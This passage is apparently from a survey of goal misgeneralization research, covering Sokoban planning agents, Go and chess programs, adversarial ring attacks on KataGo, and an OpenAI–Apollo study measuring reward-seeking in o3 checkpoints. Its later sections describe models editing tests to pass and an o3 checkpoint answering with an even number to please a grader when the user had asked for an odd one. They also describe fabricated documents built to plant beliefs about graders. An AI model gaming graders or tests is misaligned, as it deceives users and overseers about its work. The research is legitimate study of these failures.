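using the weights for "never" on squares along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. "Random" means that the researchers added the weights of an untrained probe instead.

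| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Random | Route for a box | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

When the researchers changed the plan in a specific way, the agent usually carried out the changed plan, which is much stronger evidence than the probes alone. The plans also emerged during training around when the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

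### Why the agent takes short routes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how another DRC network builds its plans. They found that 59 of its 96 channels represent parts of routes. In one channel, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Erasing the memory of these 59 channels lowered the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

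The network's weights extend each route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. A wall produces negative values, which travel back along the route and erase it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Four more networks, trained with different random seeds, developed similar structures.

The reward function gave this agent 10 points for solving a level, 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.1 for every step. Shorter routes therefore earned more. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the route channels do not represent length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because shorter routes connect sooner, and the first complete route suppresses the others.

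In one test, researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the memory of a trained agent's network, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes needed two more squares, the agent chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter one.

"Take the route that connects first" is a proxy for "take the shortest route". By working out the mechanism, the researchers found a situation in which the two routes differ, which someone who only rearranged boxes and walls might never have found. The departure from the reward function is minor, and Taufeeque and colleagues call it benign. They think the value network probably takes length into account by counting the active squares. If so, the policy and the value network learned different things, as they did in CoinRun.

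Taufeeque and colleagues describe their agent as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Researchers had discussed this possibility since 2019, mostly without clear examples.

### Planning and the written goal

An agent that plans a route to a target seems closer to holding the written goal than one that always runs right. Bush and colleagues decoded their agent's plans and found that it adapted them when the researchers added boxes and targets, or made walls appear and disappear. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, trained on 10-by-10 boards, solved a 40-by-40 level after they strengthened the weights that maintain its routes. An agent that had memorised a direction or a place could not have done either.

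But the search only connects boxes to whatever the network treats as a target. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, routes begin where filters respond to the colours of boxes and targets in the picture. If someone added red tiles that look like targets but earn no reward, the agent might plan excellent routes to them. Both studies were designed to explain planning, not to separate targets from lookalikes, so they provide little evidence about whether it would.

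The varied training levels may explain more than the planning does. Sokoban levels have targets in many places, so no single location could serve as a proxy. If a planning agent had trained in the corner maze, it might have planned routes to the corner. It would also have been better than a cue-follower at reaching the corner in unfamiliar mazes, which would make a wrong goal more consequential.

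Planning makes the goal easier to inspect, because if researchers know where a search begins and ends, they can check which features of the picture produce those endpoints.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such checks can identify a goal objectively. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is only aware of searching for something yellow. Whether "cheese" describes its goal well depends partly on what other yellow things are around. Inspection could show that the mouse detects yellow, but researchers would still need to put it among other yellow things to see how that affects its behavior.

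Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the same goal can take too many internal forms for a probe to recognise. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a demanding test because networks that compute the same function can have very different weights. Activations on shared inputs might have been more informative. The similar structures in five Sokoban networks suggest that a goal's internal form can be fairly stable, at least when the game and the network design stay the same.

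### Reading goals from other networks

Both the maze network and the Sokoban networks are small, and their layers are laid out like the game board, so researchers could see the cheese and the routes in the activations. But Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of their network's 96 channels, and could not explain why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changed the agent's plan.

Shrinking a network can make it easier to interpret. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes Pong agents trained with a penalty that removes unnecessary connections. The agents needed as few as 37 parameters to reach an average score of 21. Inspecting them showed that they relied on the position of the opponent's paddle, which is a proxy for the ball's position because the opponent follows the ball. Other researchers had already found this flaw, so the result is mainly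 a check on the method.

AI systems can now do some of this inspection themselves. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and the question Bush and colleagues studied, but no access to the Bush paper or the web. The research agents recovered an average of 8.33 of that paper's 11 main findings. They did better at training probes than at changing the Sokoban agent's plans, and they missed the bidirectional search. The models behind the research agents may have seen the paper during training, although other systems built on the same models recovered only 6–19% of the findings.

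Language models are harder to interpret because their activations do not form a map of the world. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a grid written as text and told it which square to reach. Their probes correctly identified about 70% of the squares from the model's activations and usually placed the goal within two squares of its actual position. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the grid decoded by the probes. Many apparent failures may therefore have come from a mistaken map rather than a different goal. Some of these matches could be coincidence, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one leads towards the goal.

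The model also sometimes pursued keys it had no use for. When the grid contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its behaviour resembles that of the agent that collected too many keys in Langosco and colleagues' experiment, although here the goal came from a prompt rather than a reward function.

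Their causal evidence is weaker than the evidence from Sokoban, because they could alter the model's moves only by changing the activations in every layer at once. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports a similar gap between what language models represent and what they use. Of the models it covers, only Gemma-3-27B had a specific planning site where changes affected the output.

Some newer methods translate activations directly into words. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained an interpreter to list the instructions that a language model is following, using only activations from the last 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the model's response. The interpreter's score rises with each instruction it recovers and falls with each one it invents. Its average score was 0.754 out of 1, compared with 0.532 for the best earlier method.

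This could help reveal instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. Gressel and colleagues could train and grade their interpreter because the correct instructions were in the prompt, but for a goal learned through reinforcement learning, researchers have no known correct answer to check against. If an interpreter's output named cheese as the maze agent's goal, researchers would still have to move the cheese away from the corner to find out when that was true.

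## Go and chess programs trained only to win

Small agents in mazes often learned a proxy for their reward, even when the reward function was a single correct line. Go and chess programs also train on a one-line reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but their play mostly fits the written goal. They will give up points or pieces, which normally correlate with winning, if that makes a win more likely.

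In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White gets a few bonus points, called *komi*. The final count gives both a winner and a margin of victory, but a program trained only to win receives no extra reward for a large margin.

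### How AlphaZero learns from wins and losses

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended this method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero. AlphaZero started with the rules of each game and a network with random weights, but no human games or advice about strategy.

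The network takes in a position *s* and produces two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The list **p** gives a probability for each move, so this part of the network is the policy. The number *v* estimates the final result, so this part is the value network. Leading chess programs of the time, such as Stockfish, instead scored a position by adding up features that human experts had chosen, including each side's remaining pieces, pawn structure and king safety. Those features are proxies for winning that programmers wrote in by hand.

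AlphaZero's training repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, AlphaZero runs a *tree search*, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. Each pass through the tree favours moves that the policy rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier passes have rarely tried. When a pass reaches a new position, the network estimates its value. If the game is over at that point, the rules give the actual result instead.
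2. AlphaZero picks moves for both players according to how often the search visited each one, and continues until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network, and the new version plays the next games.

The fourth step minimizes

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2$$

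The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second measures how far the policy is from **π**, the share of search visits each move received. The third keeps the weights small.

Suppose the policy gives a 70% probability to capturing a bishop and 30% to a quiet move. The search finds that the capture loses the queen two moves later, so it uses 15 of its 100 passes on the capture and 85 on the quiet move. Training then moves the policy towards 15% and 85%. Reaching those values would lower the second term from about 1.08 to 0.42. If *v* was 0.1 and AlphaZero goes on to win the game, the first term is 0.81, and training moves *v* towards 1.

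A simple policy gradient strengthens every move from a won game, including the bad ones. AlphaZero's policy learns to match the search in every position, even in games it lost. Game results affect the policy only indirectly, through the value estimates and any finished games the search reaches. A habit of capturing pieces therefore weakens whenever the search finds that a capture leads to a worse position.

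Self-play also avoids the problem of a reward that the agent never reaches, because when two equally bad players play Go, one of them still wins. The program therefore has both wins and losses to learn from at the start, and its opponent gets stronger as it does.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. The fully trained program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

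### Winning and winning by a lot

A bigger lead usually makes a win more likely, so the margin is an obvious proxy for a Go program to learn. But a move that raises the expected margin can also raise the risk of losing. Suppose one move wins by 1 point with probability 0.99, another wins by 30 points with probability 0.95, and any loss is by 10 points. The second move has a higher expected margin but a lower chance of winning.

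| Reward | Move that wins by 1 | Move that wins by 30 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 |
| Points of margin | 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 | 28.5 − 0.5 = 28.0 |

A program that maximizes the first reward picks the safer move, and a program that maximizes the second picks the riskier one. In fact, the second program would prefer the riskier move even if it usually lost. If *p* is the probability of winning by 30, that move has the higher average margin whenever

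$$30p - 10(1 - p) > 0.89$$

which is true for any *p* above about 0.27. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) gives this as a reason not to replace AlphaGo Zero's reward with the score, because a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point.

This conflict depends on uncertainty. A program that could calculate the whole game perfectly would win whenever a win was available, even if it maximized the margin it could guarantee. Real programs have to estimate their chances, so the choice of reward matters.

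AlphaGo's play fits the first row of the table. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis said at the press conference that "AlphaGo always tries to maximize its probability of winning" (quoted in VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017), and added that it does not try to maximize the margin. Andy Okun, who reported from the event, wrote that AlphaGo had let Ke close the gap to half a point. Professional players suggested that AlphaGo tends to play slowly when ahead, and that if it started with a three-stone advantage, it might give its opponent many chances to catch up.

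Observers had seen hints of this a year earlier. A professional called move 80 of AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol "slack". Kierulf (2016), in *Four More Games*, wondered whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was removing the remaining possibilities in that area to reduce the risk of losing.

But these programs also lose points without making a win any safer. If a win is already certain, throwing away three points leaves the probability of winning unchanged, so the reward gives the program no reason to avoid it. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) attributes AlphaZero's clearly suboptimal moves in won games to this indifference. Similarly, a slow win in chess earns the same reward as a quick one. Irpan (2016), in *AlphaGo LSD*, makes the related point that AlphaGo does not compare margins and then choose the safer option. AlphaGo does not maximize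 the margin, so points matter only as far as they affect its chance of winning.

A won endgame therefore helps show whether a program is pursuing the win or the margin, since a program that pursued the margin would keep trying to gain points. *SAI* (2019) describes an experiment that makes the alternative explanation, that these programs just play endgames badly, less likely. It compared Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, with SAI, a related program that can aim for high scores. The researchers took 20 wins by each program on a small 9-by-9 board and had two strong amateurs review them without knowing which program had played. The reviewers found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's 20 games, compared with 11 of Leela Zero's 20. Leela Zero was better at winning, though. The researchers drew each program's sample from 200 games, of which Leela Zero had won all 200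 and SAI had won 194.

*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) explains that SAI's network also learned from wins and losses. From those results it learns the two parameters of a curve that describes the chance of winning, and one of them can be read as the expected final margin. Two settings, chosen for each match, determine how strongly SAI aims for a high score. So a network can learn from wins and losses and still support a program that pursues the margin, if the search is set to do so.

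### When the margin is the reward

Pasqualini and colleagues also tested the score itself as the reward, by modifying Leela Zero to predict and maximize the final score difference. They trained it on a 9-by-9 board with 1.4 million games of self-play. Training stalled early, and the resulting program was about 1,500 Elo points weaker than a version of SAI with a comparable amount of training. A gap that large implies that it would win less than one game in 5,000.

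One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, beat the program in 14 of 15 games. The program had a clear advantage several times, but in balanced positions it repeatedly tried to increase its lead instead of settling for a narrow victory, and it lost as a result. It also failed to sacrifice a few stones for a better result later, which programs trained to win do readily.

The arithmetic above predicts this overreaching. But a program that misjudges its chances will sometimes overreach whatever its reward is, and this one was weak enough that some of its losses must have been mistakes. The researchers also promoted a new version of the network only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against the current best, so selection between versions favoured winning even though the training signal was the score. The experiment is good evidence that a small change to the reward can make a program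 much worse at winning, but weaker evidence about how much of the decline came from a different goal and how much from less stable training.

Designers can include the margin of victory in the objective as well as winning. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, maximizes a combination of its estimated chance of winning and a nonlinear function of the score. The method in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* needs only a ranking of outcomes, so a designer can rank large wins above small ones without deciding how many points a given chance of winning is worth.

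### A chess network that can fail to finish won games

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess program that does not search. They took positions from 10 million online games and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. A transformer, the type of network that most language models use, learned to predict these estimates. The program plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess.

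This program sometimes fails to win when it is overwhelmingly ahead. In one position it could have forced checkmate in three moves, but it chose a move that led to mate in five. A two-move delay doesn't matter by itself, but the program might choose a different winning plan on the next move, and another on the move after that.

This happens because the researchers recorded every forced mate that Stockfish found as a 100% chance of winning, regardless of how many moves it would take. They also sorted the estimates into 128 bins, so the network cannot distinguish between values above about 99.2%. When several moves fall in the top bin, the program chooses among them more or less at random. Its input does not include the game's earlier moves, so it can't stick to a plan and may accidentally draw by repeating a position three times. A longer game also gives it more chances to make a mistake.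 If each extra move carries a 0.5% chance of a serious mistake, 50 extra moves carry a 22% chance of at least one.

Ruoss and colleagues fixed the indecision by restoring some search. If the program's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played whichever of them Stockfish ranked highest.

The program never received a reward for winning, so this case doesn't show that such a reward produced some other goal. It learned by supervised training to reproduce Stockfish's estimates. An estimate of 100% can be right if Stockfish plays the rest of the game but wrong if the transformer does. Self-play would tend to correct this, since a program that made aimless moves in winning positions would sometimes draw, and training would then lower its estimates for those positions. The transformer's training included no such feedback.

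### Cyclic attacks on Go programs

Superhuman Go programs can also lose to opponents that play Go badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict the copy's replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

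The attacker lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Amateur humans beat the attacker, but a Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a strong player almost certain to win.

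In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from these positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that further training let the attacker beat the improved versions. They also tried two defences of their own. They trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds, and they separately trained a new Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer.

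| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with defensive training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with defensive training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
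| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences in the table removed the weakness, even at amounts of search that make the KataGo versions far stronger than human players. They did make attacks harder to find. For example, after the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh attacker that won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The table doesn't rank the defences, because the attackers differ between programs.

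Training against any fixed attack took little compute and worked, but it did not protect against slight variations. The attackers changed the size of the ring or the arrangement of stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human player. One attacker also found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones in a position where it can't legally recapture. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 search steps.

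KataGo's developer had suggested that the problem might come from convolutional networks, which process the board in small patches and so might learn a local test for whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. The vision transformer processes the board differently and still lost, so this can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays against itself meets one style of opponent, and it has no need to learn to defend a ring if that opponent hasn't learned to attack one.

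An attacker like this resembles the adversary in minimax regret training. The theorem for that method guarantees good performance everywhere only if training gets close to the best possible worst case. Nine rounds of attack and defence didn't get that close in Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions.

### Failures of skill and failures of goal

The cyclic attacks look more like a failure of skill than goal misgeneralization. If KataGo were pursuing something other than winning, such as large connected groups, more search should make it better at getting that thing, and it would have no particular reason to lose less often. But the attacker's win rate against the 2022 version fell from 97% to 72% as the amount of search increased. Wang and colleagues also found that more search made KataGo evaluate the decisive positions more accurately. KataGo's estimates also suggest a failure of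 skill. They show a near-certain win until the danger is close and then a near-certain loss, and its moves would be sensible if those estimates were right.

Tseng and colleagues describe the problem as a failure to represent the ring, a feature that amateurs easily learn. The CoinRun agents seemed to have a similar gap, but their missing feature, the coin, was the goal itself. KataGo can still recognise that it has lost once the capture is in view.

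An earlier attack by Wang and colleagues is harder to classify. Go ends when both players pass, and their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too soon. KataGo had surrounded a large area that contained a few of the attacker's stones. Human players would usually agree that such stones are dead and remove them, but the computer rules KataGo trained and played under leave them in place, so the area didn't count and KataGo lost. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. One could describe KataGo's policy as playing to win by human conventions instead of by the written rules.

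Search weakened this attack too, because two passes in a row end the game and even a short search can reach the actual result. When KataGo used eight search steps per move, the attacker won 88% of games if it simulated KataGo's search in full and 15% if it used an approximation that needed less computation. Forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the outcome stopped the attack completely.

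The ring failures can also be described as failures of a learned proxy. KataGo's search rarely reaches the end of the game, so it mostly maximizes its network's estimate of winning, and in ring positions that estimate doesn't match the actual prospects of winning. Whether the program "really" pursues the win then depends on how much weight to give the search and how much to give the estimate. The two sides in an argument about AlphaZero disagree about the same thing.

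### The argument over whether reward becomes the aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is a signal that changes the network, and that the trained agent need not pursue reward at all. Textbooks, by contrast, often describe reinforcement learning as producing an agent that tries to maximize reward.

His example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a reward button after each success. Each press triggers a training update that strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as detecting rubbish and moving towards it. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates, but its training has not reinforced plans to press it. Pressing the button would also change the robot's motivations, so a robot that wanted to tidy up would have a reason to leave it alone.

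One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should favour agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as running to the right in CoinRun.

The essay is mainly about policy gradient methods, where the network chooses actions without any built-in search. Turner accepts that some systems would pursue reward, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans explicitly to maximize it. He does not expect the same of a tree search that relies on a learned value network, as AlphaZero's does. In a footnote, he suggests that the difference probably depends mainly on how much of the computation comes from search during play. He thinks a program like AlphaZero could pursue something that correlated with reward in training, whether winning, capturing pieces or something less familiar.

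The writer Gwern Branwen disagreed. He pointed out that with enough search, AlphaZero's tree would reach the end of every line of play, where the rules give the true result, so errors in the learned estimates would no longer matter. On this view, the network just stores past search results to save time, and the system as a whole optimizes the reward. If capturing a piece leads to a loss, the search will find the loss and reject the capture, however often captures went with winning before. Gwern cited Go programs, which give up territory to secure a win when ahead and take large risks when behind.

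Turner agreed that a system pursues reward if most of its optimization comes from searching directly on the reward, but he denied that AlphaZero is such a system. The disagreement is partly about what AlphaZero's search contributes in practice, and partly about whether a tendency that holds as search grows without bound also applies to a program that has a few seconds to move.

AlphaGo's disregard for the margin of victory counts against the idea that these programs pursue whatever usually accompanied a win. AlphaGo also broke human rules of thumb about how to win. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a game in which it placed six stones along the second line from the edge, a sequence that most players would reject immediately. The moves gained only 4 points of territory and gave White a strong position, but they kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo went on to gain a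 winning advantage. The paper attributes much of AlphaGo's ability to judge the whole board to the value network, so the game is evidence that training can tie a learned estimate closely to winning, as well as for the power of search.

SAI is better evidence for Gwern's side because it shows that the quantity a search maximizes can determine what the program pursues. The CoinRun agents had no such setting, so any goal they had was entirely in the learned weights.

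Komi provides some evidence for Turner's side. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* notes that programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which trained with a komi of 7.5 points, can't be used in games with a komi of 6.5. If White is on course to win by half a point with a komi of 7.5, the same position is a half-point loss with 6.5, but the value network still rates it as a win. The network has learned to estimate the chance of winning under the training rules, and the search can correct that estimate only when it looks far enough ahead to count the final score.

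Ruoss and colleagues measured how much search adds in chess. They entered AlphaZero in a tournament with and without it:

| Version of AlphaZero | Elo rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| Value network only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Both networks, with 400 search passes per move | 2470 | 95.6% |

A lead of 478 rating points over the value network alone corresponds to scoring about 94% of the available points against it. Search therefore contributes a great deal, but even without it, KataGo's policy network is comparable to one of the top 100 players in Europe. The policy and value networks also owe much of their skill to earlier searches, which the policy was trained to copy. This makes it hard to separate the networks' contribution from that of search.

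The cyclic attacks provide some evidence for each side. More search reduces the losses, which fits Gwern's argument. But KataGo still lost 72% of games when it searched 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. At any practical amount of search, the program's moves in such positions depend on a badly wrong estimate.

Gwern's description therefore seems right near the end of a game, where the search can reach the actual result. Turner is right that earlier in the game, the program chooses moves using a learned estimate. That estimate predicts wins well in positions like those in self-play, but can fail in others.

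None of this evidence can show whether the programs pursue winning or reward itself. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. AlphaZero never faces that choice, because the rules of the game determine its reward and no legal move can change that. Saying that AlphaZero optimizes reward, in Gwern's sense, therefore means only that it tries to win.

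Turner's conclusion may also be less secure for language models. He later wrote that he had been wrong to rely on the argument that agents can't learn to seek reward because they don't know about it early in training. A language model has already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could reinforce plans to get it. He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer unless someone trains for it deliberately. One way to check this is to run tests that change what a model believes about its grader.

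### What games supply that other tasks lack

Go and chess have exact rules, so AlphaZero can look ahead and compute exactly how each move changes the board. A robot or a trading program has to predict consequences with a learned model or a rough simulation, and a search can find plans that appear to work only because the model is wrong.

The reward is also correct everywhere. Checkmate wins the game even in positions that nobody has ever seen, so unusual situations in training always push the program towards the written goal. In most other tasks, people writing a reward have to guess how it will work in situations they haven't considered. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) adds that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they see as a way to get it. In chess, that would mean giving points for captured pieces as well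 as for winning. AlphaZero's designers could leave such points out because self-play produces enough wins and losses to learn from.

Playing against opponents also discourages many proxies for winning. If a chess program valued captured pieces too highly, a stronger version could bait it with a piece and win, and training would then reduce the habit. By contrast, nothing in ordinary CoinRun levels penalized an agent for running right. Self-play still penalizes only the mistakes that the current opponent can exploit, which is presumably why the weakness against rings remained after millions of games.

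Finally, the program searches through possible moves during play, using the same rules that define the reward. A CoinRun program with a copy of the game and the coin rule could in principle have done the same, trying out routes in advance and finding a moved coin even if its policy had only learned to run right. Langosco and colleagues' agents had to act on the policy alone. The Go and CoinRun systems differed in almost everything besides the goal that affects what a program learns to pursue, so the contrast between them is weak evidence that it is easier to train a program to pursue winning than to pursue coins.

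## Language models trained to earn a score

A CoinRun agent begins training with no concept of a coin, and AlphaZero begins with only the rules of its game. A language model has already trained on a large amount of human text before reinforcement learning starts, so it probably has workable concepts of tests, graders, users and the companies that build models. The reward can still be very short. In a programming task, for example, a developer can run some tests on the model's code and award a point if they all pass:

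`reward = 1 if all_tests_pass(code) else 0`

The written goal here is code that passes the tests, which developers reward because they want code that works. Code that passes the tests usually does work, so a model that scores well might be pursuing either goal. It might also be pursuing the approval of whatever is grading it, or have no general aim and rely on habits that earned reward in training. The table shows where these possibilities would lead to different behaviour.

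| What the model learned | Ordinary task | The tests are faulty and the model can edit them | The model believes that graders like single quotation marks and users like double ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write code that works | Writes working code | Leaves the tests alone | Uses double |
| To pass the tests | Writes working code | Edits the tests | Has no reason to use either |
| To get the grader's approval | Writes working code | Edits the tests if it expects approval for that | Uses single |
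| Habits from training | Writes working code | Edits the tests if the task resembles one where that worked | Has no reason to use either |

### Why ordinary behaviour does not reveal reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines a model as more reward-seeking the more its beliefs about its grader guide its behaviour. The grader may be a program that scores the model in training or evaluation, or a monitor that watches it after release. A model that earns a lot of reward without representing the grader does not count as a reward-seeker, so the definition is compatible with Turner's argument that training on reward need not make an agent want it. The definition includes models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding modification.

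A reward-seeker usually acts the same as a model that does what its developers intend, because graders mostly reward what developers intend. More varied training doesn't necessarily help. Moving the coin in CoinRun changed the agents because they then lost points by running to the right, but a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly loses no points in any situation the developers add.

Researchers can sometimes read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a test in which the user asked for a random odd number while a stray-looking block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 model saved late in training reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

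A model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and its written reasoning often doesn't match what it then does. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of responses and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

Telling the model in the prompt what the grader wants has problems too. A capable model may disbelieve the claim or recognise the test. One model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward this, and a researcher who looked only at its choice would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its reason.

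### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents instead. To create the belief that graders prefer list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) to ordinary loops, they had a language model write about 4,600 articles, memos and other texts set in a world where this is true. The documents describe only what graders prefer, because if they also described AI models complying, the trained model might comply by imitation.

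An early version of the method used one belief at a time and failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns what graders like might infer that users like the same things, and do them for the users' sake.

The final version therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader, G, prefers some feature *f* and another party, D, prefers the alternative. A second copy trains on the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce *f*:

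$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. It would be zero if the beliefs made no difference, and negative if the model followed the other party's preference.

A rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move, so for most averages the researchers use log-odds:

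$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41, and a rise from 89% to 99% is 2.50.

The main experiments used three style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether code should catch errors or stop when they occur. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which the researchers included as a control because they expected it to matter least to a model writing code.

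### Checking the method on models with a known aim

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary model is trying to please, so the researchers first tested the method on *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a known trait. They made three from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. To make each one, they told the original model to act on behalf of the chosen party and kept the runs in which it did. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own aim, and trained it on the result.

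On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three models. For example, when the documents contrasted graders with users, the two copies of the grader-pleasing model differed by 81 percentage points in their use of comprehensions.

The results were less convincing for the user-pleasing model, which sided slightly with the grader over users on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers note that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and that other checks had shown the user-pleasing model to be the least thoroughly trained of the three. It had still moved towards users compared with the original. The method is therefore more trustworthy for measuring whether a model has become more reward-seeking than for deciding which party it cares about most. The researchers also acknowledge that their training probably gave the organisms surface-level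 patterns instead of deep preferences, so detecting those patterns is easier than detecting a goal that developed over a long training run.

### The rise during o3's training

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI had used to improve o3's capabilities. None had received safety training, so the results do not show how much reward-seeking would remain after it.

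The researchers trained 36 copies of every checkpoint, one for each combination of the six possible pairs of the four parties, three style choices and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets placed the coding in a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers measured only the style of the code.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew against all three other parties from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, while the gaps between those parties changed much less. This difference matters because a general increase in how strongly the model responds to documents would probably have affected every pair.

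The rise was clear on short Python tasks and the promise test described below. On one set of ethical dilemmas, however, the researchers calculated only a 17% probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown. They do not know why the results differ.

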